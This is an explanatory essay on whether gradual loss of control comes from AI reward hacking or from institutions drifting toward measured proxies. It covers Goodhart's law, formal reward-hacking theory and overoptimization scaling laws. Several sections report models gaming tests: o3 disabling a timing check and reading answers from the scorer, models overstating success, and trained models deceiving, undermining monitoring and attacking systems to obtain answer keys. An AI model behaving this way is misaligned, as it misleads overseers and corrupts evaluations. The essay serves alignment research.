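# Reward hacking by AI models and proxy drift in institutions: which one the gradual loss-of-control story needs

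## The story of losing control by degrees, and the two mechanisms read into it

Gradual loss of control is an AI risk scenario in which humanity stops steering its own future without a war, a coup or any single day on which things went wrong. AI systems take over more and more of the work of companies, governments and police forces. They work to improve easily measured numbers, which slowly stop reflecting what people wanted when they chose them. By the time enough people see the problem, they can no longer reverse it.

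The best-known version of this story is *What failure looks like*, an essay that the AI researcher Paul Christiano published on the web forum LessWrong in March 2019. Christiano thought failure would probably not look like the stock picture, in which a malicious system surprises its makers and quickly overpowers everyone. His scenario has no data behind it, and he says that none of the concerns are new. He also did not think it was the most likely future. In the comments under the essay, he said his median outcome was that people solve the problem well enough to avoid catastrophe.

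The essay has two parts, and the gradual story is Part I. Clarke (2020), in *Clarifying "What failure looks like"*, set out to explain only Part I because he found it more confusing and nebulous than Part II.

### What Part I describes

The argument starts from what trial and error can do. Suppose someone wants Bob to vote for Alice. They can try many pitches and keep the ones that work, or they can build a predictive model of Bob and search it for whatever gets his vote. Either method works for any goal that can be measured easily and quickly. Now suppose they want to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, based on whether her winning would help create the kind of society he wants. They can't quickly measure whether they have succeeded, so to do it well they have to understand why a piece of advice would help him.

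Christiano lists more pairs like this. Persuading someone is easier to measure than helping them find out what is true. A police force can count reported crimes much more easily than crimes it prevented. Reported life satisfaction stands in for a good life, and wealth on paper stands in for real control over resources. The first item in each pair is a *proxy*, a measurable quantity that people use in place of a goal that is hard to measure.

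Even without AI, proxies are easier to pursue than the goals behind them. Machine learning, in which developers automatically adjust a program until it performs well on data or on a score, widens the gap because it can search through far more strategies than people could try by hand. This adds to existing pressures within institutions to favour what they can count. People still influence what happens by thinking and talking about the future they want, which works against this trend. Christiano expects that kind of reasoning to weaken relative to reasoning sharpened by trial and error.

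Institutions build proxies to harness the new power, and over time the proxies diverge from the goals. Companies deliver value to consumers as measured by profit, until the profit comes mostly from manipulating consumers, capturing regulators, extortion and theft. Investors who want their money to have an effect in the world end up surrounded by advisers who manipulate them into thinking it has. Legislators pass laws that seem to address real problems, and eventually keep up that appearance by weakening the public's ability to perceive the problems.

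The story depends on its last step, in which correction fails. Without that step, it is a list of abuses that people fix as they come up. Christiano grants that for a while people will notice the failures, improve the proxies and impose ad hoc restrictions. Then the system gets too complicated for unaided human reasoning, and fixing proxies is itself left to trial and error. Trial and error needs a measurable target, so the repairs have the same fault as the proxies. Eventually large reforms run into the combined resistance of "millions of optimizers pursuing simple goals". A state that seriously slows the process falls behind economically and militarily. Educated people disagree in good faith about whether anything is wrong, because for a while people really are getting richer, and the forces at work look a lot like ordinary corporate lobbying.

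Part II adds a different danger, that training may produce systems that seek influence. These systems would score well in training because doing so is a good way to get influence. They make themselves useful until a shock, such as a war or a serious cyberattack, gives them reason to stop, and then people suddenly lose control.

Part I leaves open whether institutions or AI systems are pursuing the measurable goals. In places Christiano clearly means institutions. He writes that machine learning will increase "our ability" to get what we can measure, and in his examples corporations chase profit and police forces chase low complaint counts. Elsewhere he means the machines, as when he mentions the "long-term purposes being pursued by AI systems". He also introduces both parts as the most important problems "if we fail to solve intent alignment".

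Christiano uses *intent alignment* to mean that an AI system is trying to do what its user or operator wants it to do. The definition concerns motive, not competence, so a system that buys apples because it wrongly believes its operator wants them still counts as aligned. So does a system whose operator wants something that is bad for everyone else. Systems that faithfully try to do what their operators want should prevent Part I if it depends on a failure of intent alignment, but not if it depends on what the operators themselves are pursuing. Christiano later clarified what he had in mind, but the story may not depend on everything he intended.

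### One police force, two failures

*Reward hacking* starts in training, when developers adjust a model with a *reward signal*, the score that determines which of its behaviours training strengthens. A model hacks its reward when it scores well in a way its developers did not intend and would reject if they saw it. This definition is based on the model's behaviour, so one can apply it without deciding what the model was "trying" to do.

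In *proxy drift*, institutions move toward what they measure and away from what people want, and they move society the same way. This can happen with or without a misbehaving model. In the purest case, every model is *obedient*, meaning that it does what its deployer (the firm, agency or person using it) asks, by means the deployer accepts, even when the request is to raise a poor proxy.

One of Christiano's own illustrations fits either mechanism. He imagines law enforcement driving down complaints and raising the public's reported sense of security, eventually by hiding its failures, suppressing complaints and manipulating citizens. He does not say whether the police chiefs want this, and both answers make sense but give different stories.

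A city council might judge its police force by the number of complaints it receives each quarter. The force might commission an AI model, built to its own specification, to answer written complaints.

In version A, the reward signal is the share of conversations that end without a formal complaint. The chief and the developers intend it to encourage the force to correct mistakes early. During training, the model sometimes gives a wrong filing deadline or says a matter is outside the force's powers. Those conversations end without a complaint, so training makes such answers more likely. The finished model routinely misleads complainants, which nobody at the force asked for. When an inspector finally reads the transcripts, the chief is appalled and takes the model offline.

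In version B, the model has no such habit. The chief asks it how to reduce complaints, and it gives competent advice: a longer form, an in-person appointment at a single station across town, and a polite first letter that stresses how rarely complaints succeed. The chief reads and approves each proposal, and complaints fall. The council raises the force's budget, the chief moves money from training officers to managing complaints, and neighbouring forces buy the same system because their councils also track the number of complaints. Officers behave as they did before, but most residents with a grievance have given up on complaining.

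Deception doesn't reliably distinguish the two versions, because the chief in version B could have asked for misleading letters, and a model that wrote them would still be obedient. A better test is whether the practice stops once the chief reads the transcripts. It stops in version A but not in version B, where the chief has already read them.

The two versions also need different repairs. Developers can address version A with a better reward signal or closer inspection of what the model learned, but they have nothing to fix in version B. There, the council would have to start judging the force by something other than the falling number, and it may be just as fond of that number.

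Version B doesn't need AI. In a paper first published in 1976, the psychologist Donald Campbell (2011) described American police departments under pressure over their clearance rate, the proportion of crimes they solve, rather than over the number of complaints. Some left citizens' complaints unrecorded, or delayed recording them until they had solved the case, and outsiders could hardly check because there was no independent record of the complaints. A burglar caught in the act could also get a lighter sentence by confessing to other unsolved burglaries, many of which he had probably not committed. Campbell took this evidence seriously but called it predominantly anecdotal. Seidman and Couzens, in *Getting the Crime Rate Down*, reached a compatible conclusion about the crime figures that American police forces collect, finding that they measure the amount of crime inadequately and are affected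 by how people use them.

### One name for both

People who know this territory have a ready label for version A and for version B, and it is the same label, Goodhart's law.

Around 1970 Charles Goodhart, an economist at the Bank of England, helped estimate how much money the British public would hold at given incomes and interest rates. The relationship looked quite stable, and the Bank used this as one argument for dropping its direct controls on lending in 1971, since it could now use interest rates instead. Within a couple of years the relationship had broken down for broad money, the measure the Bank preferred, though it still held for the narrower measure. Critics blamed lax policy, but Goodhart attributed much of the breakdown to the new regime itself, under which banks competed hard for deposits by offering better rates. He was intrigued that the same thing had happened in most developed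 countries, and that the relationship that failed worst was nearly always the one for whichever measure the central bank had chosen as its indicator.

Charles Goodhart joked in a footnote for a 1975 conference in Sydney that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it for purposes of control. The Spectator's *Lawgiver returns* (1986) says more plainly that a statistic that is accurate when used to observe will be inaccurate when used to control. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern wrote the popular version, "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure", in a 1997 paper about auditing British universities.

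Campbell had independently arrived at a similar law, whose second half matters here: the more people use a social indicator to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt it, and the more it distorts the activity it was supposed to monitor. In Texarkana, schools hired contractors to teach struggling children and paid the contractors according to gains in test scores. The contractors taught the answers to items on the final test. The scores stopped meaning much, and the teaching also got worse.

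All of this was about people and institutions. Alignment researchers took the law over because training a model also means pushing hard on a measurable stand-in. *Embedded Agency*, a 2019 survey of open problems in the theory of AI agents, states it as a general fact about optimization: *Embedded Agency* (2019) has optimization amplifying slight differences between what we say we want and what we really want. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, split the law into four variants, which they apply to algorithms and to human systems alike:

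- *Regressional*: whoever selects for an imperfect proxy also selects for the noise in it, so the top scorers are not as good as they look.
- *Extremal*: pushing a proxy to extreme values moves the world into a region where the old relationship with the goal no longer holds.
- *Causal*: the person relying on the proxy intervenes in a way that breaks its link with the goal, like a teacher who raises grades by changing them in the register.
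- *Adversarial*: someone else, with different goals, exploits the proxy, as in the (possibly legendary) tale of Indians who bred cobras to collect a colonial bounty on dead ones.

Some of these are worse than others. In the simplest regressional model, the measure equals the goal plus random noise. If the goal and the noise are independent, follow bell curves and vary by the same amount, a case that scores ten points above average on the measure will, on average, be five points above average on the goal. Selecting on the measure therefore still helps, but by less than the measured gain. One critic objected in *Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* that this didn't feel like something the original law was about. The objection seems right, since the relationship Goodhart described collapsed.

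How much harm over-optimizing a measure does depends partly on the gap between the measure and the goal. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak law, under which over-optimizing the measure is useless for the goal, from a strong law, under which it does harm. They prove that which law holds depends on the tail of the gap's distribution, or roughly how often the gap is enormous. Christiano's story seems to require the strong law.

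The four variants of Goodhart's law don't distinguish version A from version B. Both fit most naturally under "adversarial", though the parties differ. In version A the model exploits the proxy that the police force relies on, while in version B the force uses the model to exploit the proxy that the council relies on. Manheim and Garrabrant sort failures by how the link between proxy and goal breaks, and that can be the same in both versions. They also warn that people have stretched the term "Goodhart's law" until its meaning is perhaps ambiguous. People have kept stretching it since. In a single paragraph, *Extinction Risks from AI* (2024) applies the law to economics, to AI systems that obey the letter of their instructions, and to AI's impact on humanity as a whole.

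Christiano's essay never mentions Goodhart by name, but the title of Part I, "You get what you measure", will probably remind readers of Goodhart's law if they know it. They may then take evidence about misbehaving models as evidence about drifting institutions, or the reverse. The use of Goodhart's name for both mechanisms contributes to this confusion, as do the essay's own shifts between what institutions pursue and what AI systems pursue.

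Which mechanism does the story require? If every model were obedient and none hacked its reward, would society still follow its proxies past the point where people could turn back? If institutions measured what they cared about fairly well but models still hacked their rewards, would people still lose control gradually, or would that be a different kind of failure?

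## How a trained model comes to exploit its reward signal

In version A of the police example, the model learned to mislead complainants through ordinary training against a score that left something out. Nobody asked for this behavior or tampered with the training. Researchers have seen the same process in simple video games and in the most capable models that AI companies sell.

### From a flawed score to a learned habit

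Developers start with a task and a scorer, which gives each attempt at the task a number. For programming, the scorer is often a set of automatic tests. For conversation, it is often a *reward model*, a second model trained to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. Both kinds of scorer measure the task imperfectly, because code can pass every test and still be wrong, and people sometimes prefer the worse of two answers.

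In reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts and the scorer rates each one. The training algorithm then changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output, in small steps that make high-scoring attempts more likely. Most machine learning uses this method, called gradient descent. Training produces a *policy*, a rule that assigns a probability to each action the model could take in a situation.

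The training algorithm responds only to the score. Developers of language models usually give one reward at the end of an attempt, according to *Fitness-Seekers*, an essay from Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risks of misaligned AI. Every action in the attempt then gets the same credit. If a model writes two hundred legitimate lines of code and one line that disables a failing test, a high reward strengthens that line along with the others.

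Suppose a coding model solves 30% of problems when it tries honestly, and also has a trick that always fools the tests. If it uses the trick in a fraction *h* of its attempts, its average score is 0.3(1 − *h*) + *h*, or 0.3 + 0.7*h*. The score rises with *h*, so training favours the trick, even though the share of problems the model really solves, 0.3(1 − *h*), falls toward zero. Training can strengthen the trick only if the model sometimes uses it. In the simplest version, where a single parameter sets *h*, the push toward the trick is proportional to *h*(1 − *h*), so a rare trick spreads slowly at first and then quickly.

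Rogero (2026) collects real cases in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, a survey for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. In an early case, a program playing a boat-racing game learned to circle and pick up bonus items, and never finished the race. Models can also learn to exploit flawed signals without reinforcement learning. Researchers trained a model on chest scans labelled by doctors, and it learned to spot pneumonia partly by recognising which hospital a scan came from, since some hospitals had more pneumonia patients. It did much worse on scans from unfamiliar hospitals.

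The habit can also persist after the training that produced it. OpenAI built a reward model to give its chatbot a "nerdy" personality, but the reward model happened to score answers higher when they mentioned goblins and similar creatures, so the chatbot learned to mention them. OpenAI then trained newer models on some of the chatbot's answers, and by early 2026 several versions of ChatGPT had what Rogero calls a "seeming obsession" with goblins. This did no great harm, but it shows every step of the mechanism, including the spread to models that had never trained against the faulty reward model.

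### When a proxy is hackable

The first formal definition of the problem came from Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. They compared two reward functions: the true one, which expresses what the designer wants, and the proxy, which training uses. If *J*(π) is the average total reward that a policy π earns, the pair is *hackable* when there are two policies, π and π′, such that

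*J*proxy(π) < *J*proxy(π′) and *J*true(π) > *J*true(π′).

A proxy is hackable if switching from some policy π to another policy π′ improves the score but makes the outcome worse. If no such pair of policies exists, the proxy is *unhackable*, and training that raises the score cannot make the outcome worse. The coding model above has a hackable proxy because always using the trick scores higher on the tests than never using it, but solves fewer problems.

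Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, because the robot scores more for cleaning the attic than for cleaning the other two rooms, though the owner would rather have the other two. If the proxy rewards both the attic and the bedroom but leaves out the kitchen, it is safe, because a robot that scores higher on it never leaves the owner worse off.

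That second proxy is safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. If the robot can choose at random, the proxy becomes hackable. For example, one policy might clean only the attic, while another always cleans the kitchen and cleans the attic half the time. The proxy gives the first policy 1 and the second 0.5, but the owner gets 1 from the first and 1.5 from the second.

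This is an instance of the paper's main result, that over the set of all policies, including random ones, a proxy is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the true reward does, or if one of the two rewards gives every policy the same score. The reason is easiest to see for policies that toss a coin once at the start to choose which behavior to follow throughout. Mixing a policy that is best on both measures with one that is worst on both, in different proportions, gives every level in between. If, on the true reward, a third policy is only as good as a mixture with 40% of the best policy, but on the proxy it is as good as a mixture with 60%, then the 50% mixture scores higher than the third policy on the true reward and lower on the proxy, so the proxy is hackable. To avoid this, the two percentages must match for every policy, which means the two measures rank all policies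 the same way. Skalse and colleagues use a different argument to prove the result for policies without the initial coin toss, and show that it still holds when only policies that score close to the best on the proxy are considered.

This sounds worse than it is. The definition counts any reversal at all, however small and however unlikely training is to come across it. Skalse and colleagues themselves call it "arguably too strict", and they point out that a hackable proxy is no guarantee that hacking will happen. A dishwashing robot's proxy is technically hackable if some policy would solve climate change and leave the dishes dirty, but nobody needs to worry about training the robot out of that. The theorem rules out perfect safety for nearly all proxies and doesn't estimate the danger of any particular one. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell had shown in 2020 that, under certain assumptions, optimizing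 a proxy that omits some of what matters can drive the true reward arbitrarily low.)

Later work has moved the definition closer to what developers would regret, and a small reversal somewhere in the space of policies no longer makes a proxy hackable. *Correlated Proxies* (2024), by Laidlaw and colleagues, starts from a proxy that correlates with the true reward under an existing policy, which is usually why someone thought it a good proxy. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates their condition, the proxy is hackable if the policy that scores best on it does worse on the true reward than the existing policy.

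### How far a score can be pushed

Skalse and colleagues asked whether optimizing a proxy can do harm, and *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured when that harm sets in. Collecting enough human judgments would have cost too much, so the researchers used a "gold" reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They had it label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on those labels to serve as proxies. They then optimized a language model against a proxy and scored its answers with the gold model.

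They did this in two ways. In *best-of-n sampling*, the language model writes *n* answers and one keeps the answer with the highest proxy score, which leaves the model itself unchanged. The other way was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured the amount of optimization by the KL divergence, which is zero if the probabilities of the answers are the same as at the start and grows as they move away. With *d* for its square root, and true reward set to zero at the start, the gold score followed

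*d*(α − β*d*) for best-of-*n*, and *d*(α − β log *d*) for reinforcement learning.

The constant α is roughly how fast optimization helps at first, and β is how fast the proxy's faults reduce that benefit. Both depend on things like the size of the proxy.

With α = 1 and β = 0.1, the true reward under best-of-*n* is 0.9 at *d* = 1, 2.1 at *d* = 3, and peaks at 2.5 at *d* = 5. It then falls to 2.1 at *d* = 7 and zero at *d* = 10, beyond which the answers are worse than with no optimization. The proxy score keeps rising throughout, so anyone who watches only the proxy sees steady improvement. These constants are illustrative. Reaching *d* = 5 by best-of-*n* would take about 200 billion answers per question, while Gao and colleagues went up to 60,000, or *d* of about 3.2. They had fixed the formula after seeing data only up to 1,000 answers, and it correctly predicted the results at 60,000.

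In the formula for reinforcement learning, the peak is at *d* = e^(α/β − 1). Plugging in the same constants to compare would be misleading, because reinforcement learning needs far more KL divergence for the same change in score. Gao and colleagues found that larger proxies and more labelled data gave better results. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were barely better than chance. A larger language model gained less from optimization but, to their surprise, didn't overshoot more.

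In the bell-curve case of the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting on a noisy measure always helps a bit. Gao and colleagues point out that if this were the only effect, the gold score could never fall. It did fall after the peak, so either the noise was of a more extreme kind or the proxy was failing in some other way. Their result therefore fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's strong law, at least for this kind of scorer.

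The curve has fit later results fairly well. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fits the reinforcement-learning formula to methods that learn from human preferences without a separate reward model. When GPT-4's judgments stood in for true quality, the formula had half the error of a quadratic curve. Removing the separate reward model therefore doesn't prevent over-optimization.

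*Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) shows how the achievable gain depends on the amount of data, which Gao and colleagues had found hard to describe. In experiments with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons, the gain grew roughly with the square root of either the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever was smaller. This relationship fitted the results with an R² of 97% to 99%. More optimization therefore stops increasing the achievable gain once the KL divergence exceeds what the data can support, and adding data raises that limit slowly. If one ignores constants, doubling the gain that a thousand comparisons can support would take a trillion comparisons.

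All of these experiments use one model's scores as the ground truth. This makes the measurement possible, but the experiments can't show what happens when human judges are wrong. A scorer built from mistaken human judgments could fail earlier than these curves suggest.

### Reward hacking in frontier models

In 2022 Skalse and colleagues could still write that reward hacking had "usually been avoidable in practice". That is out of date.

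In *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, reported on tests in which it gave models long tasks in software and AI research. It looked for runs in which the model had exploited the scoring code or found the answer instead of solving the problem. For OpenAI's o3, METR identified suspicious runs by their unusually high scores or by using another model to read the transcripts, and people then reviewed those runs. For example, when asked to write a fast program, o3 wrote one that found the correct answer in the scorer's memory and disabled the timing check.

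On HCAST, METR's broad set of tasks, o3 reward hacked in 0.7% of runs. On RE-Bench, a smaller set of research tasks, it did so in roughly three runs in ten, more than 43 times as often, and on one task it did so in every run. METR thinks the rate may be higher on RE-Bench because the model could read the whole scoring function, though those tasks were also harder. Each of the two detection methods missed cases that the other caught, so the true rates may be higher.

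METR also tested whether instructions would stop o3 from hacking one of the tasks. Without any extra instruction, o3 produced a plan to hack it in 16 of 20 runs. It did so in 16 of 20 runs with "Please do not cheat", 14 with "Please do not reward hack", and 19 when asked to use only the methods the task's designer had probably intended. These results differ from the baseline by at most three runs, and METR concluded that the instructions had almost no effect. When METR described the work as helping scientists with research that had real consequences, o3 hacked in 14 of 20 runs. METR concedes that the scenario was contrived and that the model could probably detect this.

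o3 can evidently give a correct account of what the user wanted and still do something else, so ignorance of the designer's wishes doesn't explain its reward hacking. After one hack, METR asked o3 ten times whether its plan was in line with what the user intended, and it answered "no" every time. On some other tasks it reliably answered "yes". The boat in the racing game, by contrast, had no concept of what a race was for.

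METR tested the model after training had ended, and the tests didn't reward it. METR therefore takes the cheating as evidence that the model learned to cheat in training, where cheating was presumably rewarded, and carried the behavior over to tasks that looked similar. This inference seems sound, but METR didn't observe the training itself.

By 2026 the habit was interfering with attempts to measure what models can do. METR estimates a model's *time horizon*, the length of task, in terms of how long it takes a skilled person, that the model completes half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) got three very different answers depending on how it scored the runs with detected cheating:

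| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counts as failure (METR's usual rule) | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counts as success | over 270 hours | beyond what the tasks can measure |

The model had the highest rate of detected cheating of any public model METR had tested with that set-up. METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust, and it thinks the wording of the tasks may affect how often models cheat. OpenAI had the right to review and approve the post before publication, though METR says the review didn't change its conclusions.

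Other counts also show reward hacking. Rogero reports that the coding company Cursor had a model audit 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 on a programming benchmark. The auditor judged that in 63% of the successful attempts, Opus had looked up a known solution instead of working one out. The research group Transluce rated nearly 2% of real users' coding sessions as containing severe cases of overstated success or weakened checks. Studies in Rogero's survey disagree about whether more capable models hack more often. Two found that they generally do, each with one company's models as an exception, and a third found the opposite.

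A narrower worry is that a model that learns to hack in training could learn other bad behavior too. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (November 2025) studied models that learned to hack in coding environments used in Anthropic's real training runs. According to Rogero, these models became much more likely to deceive people, disrupt monitoring and sabotage safety research, none of which the hacks had required. Further training on human preferences removed this behavior from casual conversation but not from more complex tasks. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, by Golechha, Black and Bloom of the UK AI Security Institute, has since reported some of the same effect outside a company's production set-up.

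Anthropic found an odd remedy called *inoculation prompting*, in which developers tell the model during training that hacking is fine. The model still learns the hacks but shows much less of the other misbehaviour. Rogero notes that the method has gaps and that nobody understands well why it works. One reading is that going against instructions is the habit that spreads, and a model with permission to hack isn't practising it.

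In a more extreme experiment, Qi, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Training a misaligned reward seeker*, trained a large Anthropic model on 80 environments from real training that they knew to be hackable. In simulations, the trained model carried out unauthorised cyberattacks to get an answer key and was willing to tamper with its own reward. Before this training, the model never carried out such attacks. The trained model seemed well behaved where there was no clear grader to satisfy, and the researchers found no sign of research sabotage, unlike in the 2025 study. They had selected the environments for their flaws, so the experiment resembles careless training more than normal practice. Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, reported from an inquiry by METR and Redwood Research that when OpenAI's agents attacked the AI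 platform Hugging Face during an evaluation in July 2026, they were trying to get the evaluation's scorer to accept cheats.

Penalising detected hacks in training may not eliminate them, because a detector that affects the reward becomes part of the scorer. Training then reinforces whatever gets past both the detector and the original scorer. METR points to experiments at OpenAI in which models trained this way sometimes kept cheating in ways that were harder to detect. A drop in visible hacking could therefore mean that there is less hacking or that it is better hidden.

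### Exploiting a scorer and wanting reward

None of this shows that a model wants reward. A model could learn to skip any test that looks difficult without having any representation of a scorer. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) gives roughly this example. It also points out that a model might care only about what its grader rewards and never hack anything, because good behaviour happens to score best.

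Redwood Research uses *fitness-seeking* for motivations that aim at doing well in training and selection. One kind of fitness-seeker would pursue reward for the whole current attempt, another would pursue credit for its current action alone, and a third would try to be the model that developers deploy, even if that meant getting less reward. Redwood Research contrasts all of them with *schemers*, which do well in training as a means to some further goal. It classes rote habits, such as hard-coding the expected answers to faulty tests, as reward hacking rather than fitness-seeking.

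The difference matters most when circumstances change. A model with a habit will probably repeat it where the tests look familiar and behave normally elsewhere, whereas a model that seeks reward could work out what a new scorer rewards and invent a hack it never used in training.

Redwood Research argues that training might produce such motivations because "do whatever scores well" is one simple goal that works on every training task, so training would reinforce it repeatedly. Scheming also needs reasoning about why to score well, and that reasoning may fade if it never makes a difference in training. The argument seems plausible, but it relies on guesses about which patterns training favours, and Redwood Research calls the outcome far from certain.

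Højmark and colleagues at OpenAI and Apollo Research devised a test for part of this. They trained two copies of a model on different sets of invented documents. The first set described a grader that preferred one style of code and company leaders who preferred another, and the second set swapped these preferences. Suppose the first copy uses the style its grader prefers 80% of the time, and the second copy uses that same style 20% of the time. The gap is then 60 points, which indicates that the model follows the grader. A negative gap would indicate that it follows the leaders.

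They applied this to successive versions of o3 from a training run without safety training. The gap in favour of the grader tended to grow during training, while the gaps between other authorities, such as users and company leaders, stayed near zero. As a check, they tested a model that Redwood Research had deliberately trained to hack. Its gap on one feature was 86 points, against 33 for the unmodified model. The gap changed much less in a second such model, which matched Redwood Research's impression that it had learned to hack only weakly.

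This is good evidence that reinforcement learning made o3's behaviour depend more on what it had learned about the grader. It isn't evidence that the model values reward for its own sake, a question the researchers' definition deliberately leaves open. They also tested versions that OpenAI never released.

Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* describes the misbehaviour of current models in general as "still somewhat incoherent", though moving toward fitness-seeking. The main near-term risk it raises is close to Christiano's concern. Models that try to do well only where someone can check would produce safety research that looks good but isn't, because such research is hard to check.

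### What reward hacking needs

Reward hacking needs a training process, a flawed scorer, and a gap between the behaviour and what the developers intended. Without training, an occasional lucky exploit doesn't become a habit. If the scorer ranked all behaviour as the developers would, the model would have nothing to exploit, but Skalse and colleagues' theorem suggests that developers shouldn't count on having such a scorer. If the developers wanted the behaviour, the model is doing as it was told, like the one in version B of the police example.

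A model can learn to exploit its reward signal without competition or pressure from an institution. Gao and colleagues produced their overoptimization curves with no customers, no rivals and no budget that depended on the result. A developer with a monopoly and plenty of time could train a model on flawed tests, and the model could still learn to exploit the flaw. Competition may well affect how carefully developers look for such flaws before training starts.

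## How institutions drift toward what they measure while their AI systems do as asked

Institutions can drift toward what they measure even if every AI system does what it is asked, like the model in version B of the police example. The drift starts when someone with power over an institution judges it by a number, as the council judges the force by its complaints. AI then makes the number easier to improve, so the institution moves staff and money from work that doesn't affect the number to work that does. The institutions that improve their numbers most get more budget, customers or votes, and come to make up a larger part of society. Economists explained this shift in effort long before modern AI, and the growth of the most successful institutions follows mostly from arithmetic. Both arguments hold only under certain conditions, and the evidence from real institutions is less complete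 than the theory.

### Why effort moves to the measured work

Many employers pay a fixed wage even when they could measure output and workers would respond to a bonus. In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) explained this by the fact that most jobs contain several tasks, and an employer can usually measure only some of them. One of their examples was a controversy over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to spend more time on the tested basic skills and less on curiosity, creative thinking and writing.

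In the simplest version of the model, a worker splits time between two equally tiring tasks. On a fixed wage, the worker is happy to put in a certain number of hours and has no reason to prefer either task, so will divide the hours as the employer asks. If the employer then offers a small bonus for the task that is easy to measure, the worker drops the other task completely because time spent on it earns nothing extra. If the job is worthless without that other task, the employer does best by paying no bonus. Holmstrom and Milgrom prove this for a building contractor whose customer can measure whether the work finishes on time but not courtesy or attention to detail.

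Most real trade-offs are less extreme, and they also give a more general formula. For a worker who doesn't mind risk, it comes down to

best bonus = *B*₁ − *B*₂ × *d*.

*B*₁ is the value of one more unit of measured work, *B*₂ is the value of one more unit of unmeasured work, and *d* is how much unmeasured work each extra unit of measured work displaces. Suppose *B*₁ is 3 and *B*₂ is 4. If *d* is one half, the best bonus is 1. If *d* is 1, the best bonus is −1, meaning the employer should discourage the measured work even though it is useful. Sometimes doing one task makes the other easier, so *d* is negative. The bonus should then be larger, because it also increases the unmeasured work.

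A council and its police force are in much the same position as the employers and workers Holmstrom and Milgrom wrote about. Suppose an hour of staff time once prevented one complaint and now, with the model's help, prevents five. If the council gives the same credit for each complaint it doesn't receive, that hour brings the force five times as much credit as before, while an hour spent training officers brings no more than it did and may bring none.

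AI could also have the opposite effect. If the council only wants fewer than 100 complaints a quarter, the force can use AI to reach that target in a fifth of the time and spend the rest on training. A force could also follow Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice on designing jobs, which is to put the easily measured tasks in one job with strong incentives and the others in a second job with weak ones. It could give the measurable work to AI and pay its officers a fixed wage to do everything else. But this works only if the force gains nothing by going past the target. If the council ranks its force against neighbouring forces that have the same model, the force always has a reason to cut complaints further.

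### What happens to whatever the measure leaves out

Shifting effort toward measured work isn't bad in itself, since that work may be more useful. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) presents a model of when it does harm. People value several features of the world and have limited resources to produce them. A designer gives a machine a proxy that covers only some of those features. The machine then raises the proxy step by step, changing everything else in whatever way helps raise it.

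They illustrate it with a system that ranks online posts, but the same arithmetic fits a police force. Say that people value four things about the force: quick responses, solved crimes, fair treatment and crime prevention. Each has a score of zero or more, and the total value is the sum of the scores. The squares of the four scores can add up to at most 100, so each extra point on a feature costs more than the last. The council measures only quick responses and solved crimes. With illustrative starting scores, the force might go through these stages:

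| Stage | Quick responses, solved crimes | Fair treatment, prevention | Council's number | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 each | 6 each | 6 | 18 |
| Partway | 5 each | 5 each | 10 | 20 |
| End | about 7.1 each | 0 each | about 14.1 | about 14.1 |

At first the force actually improves. Then the council's number keeps rising while the total falls, until the public has less than it had at the start.

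The zeros in the last row follow from a general theorem. If the machine settles on a final state, every feature the proxy leaves out is at its lowest possible level. If the force still offered any fair treatment, it could raise the number further by offering slightly less and using the resources to answer calls faster, so the state would not be final.

The machine in this model is obedient in that it pursues exactly the proxy it received. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell say it may work for a user, a system designer or a company. The mathematics is the same if a council takes the designer's place and a police force takes the machine's. This makes the model useful for thinking about institutions, but it also means we can't use the theorem to tell which of the two mechanisms is at work.

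Their second theorem, that pursuing an incomplete proxy can drive total value arbitrarily low, requires a condition called compactness. Roughly, this means that nobody can keep trading one feature for another forever without running out of resources or dropping below a given level of value. The philosopher Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is too weak in one respect and too strong in another.

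The condition is too weak because the loss only follows if the neglected features can fall far enough. A police force that starts with 3 on all four features has a total of 12. If it pursues the council's number to the end, its total still rises to 14.1, because fair treatment and prevention can't go below zero. The condition is also too strong because it excludes every scale of value that has a worst possible outcome, and a proxy can surely do harm even if there is a limit to how bad things can get.

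Neth proposes two other conditions:

- *Minimal Balance*: in the best state that resources allow, at least one neglected feature is above its minimum. Pushing the proxy as far as it goes then can't produce the best state.
- *Actual Balance*: some neglected feature is above its minimum today, and every possible state with that feature at its minimum is worse than today. Pushing the proxy far enough then leaves people worse off than they are now.

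The police force meets Minimal Balance wherever it starts, because its best state has 5 of everything and a total of 20. It meets Actual Balance if it starts at 18 but not if it starts at 12, because the best total it could reach without any fair treatment is about 17.3.

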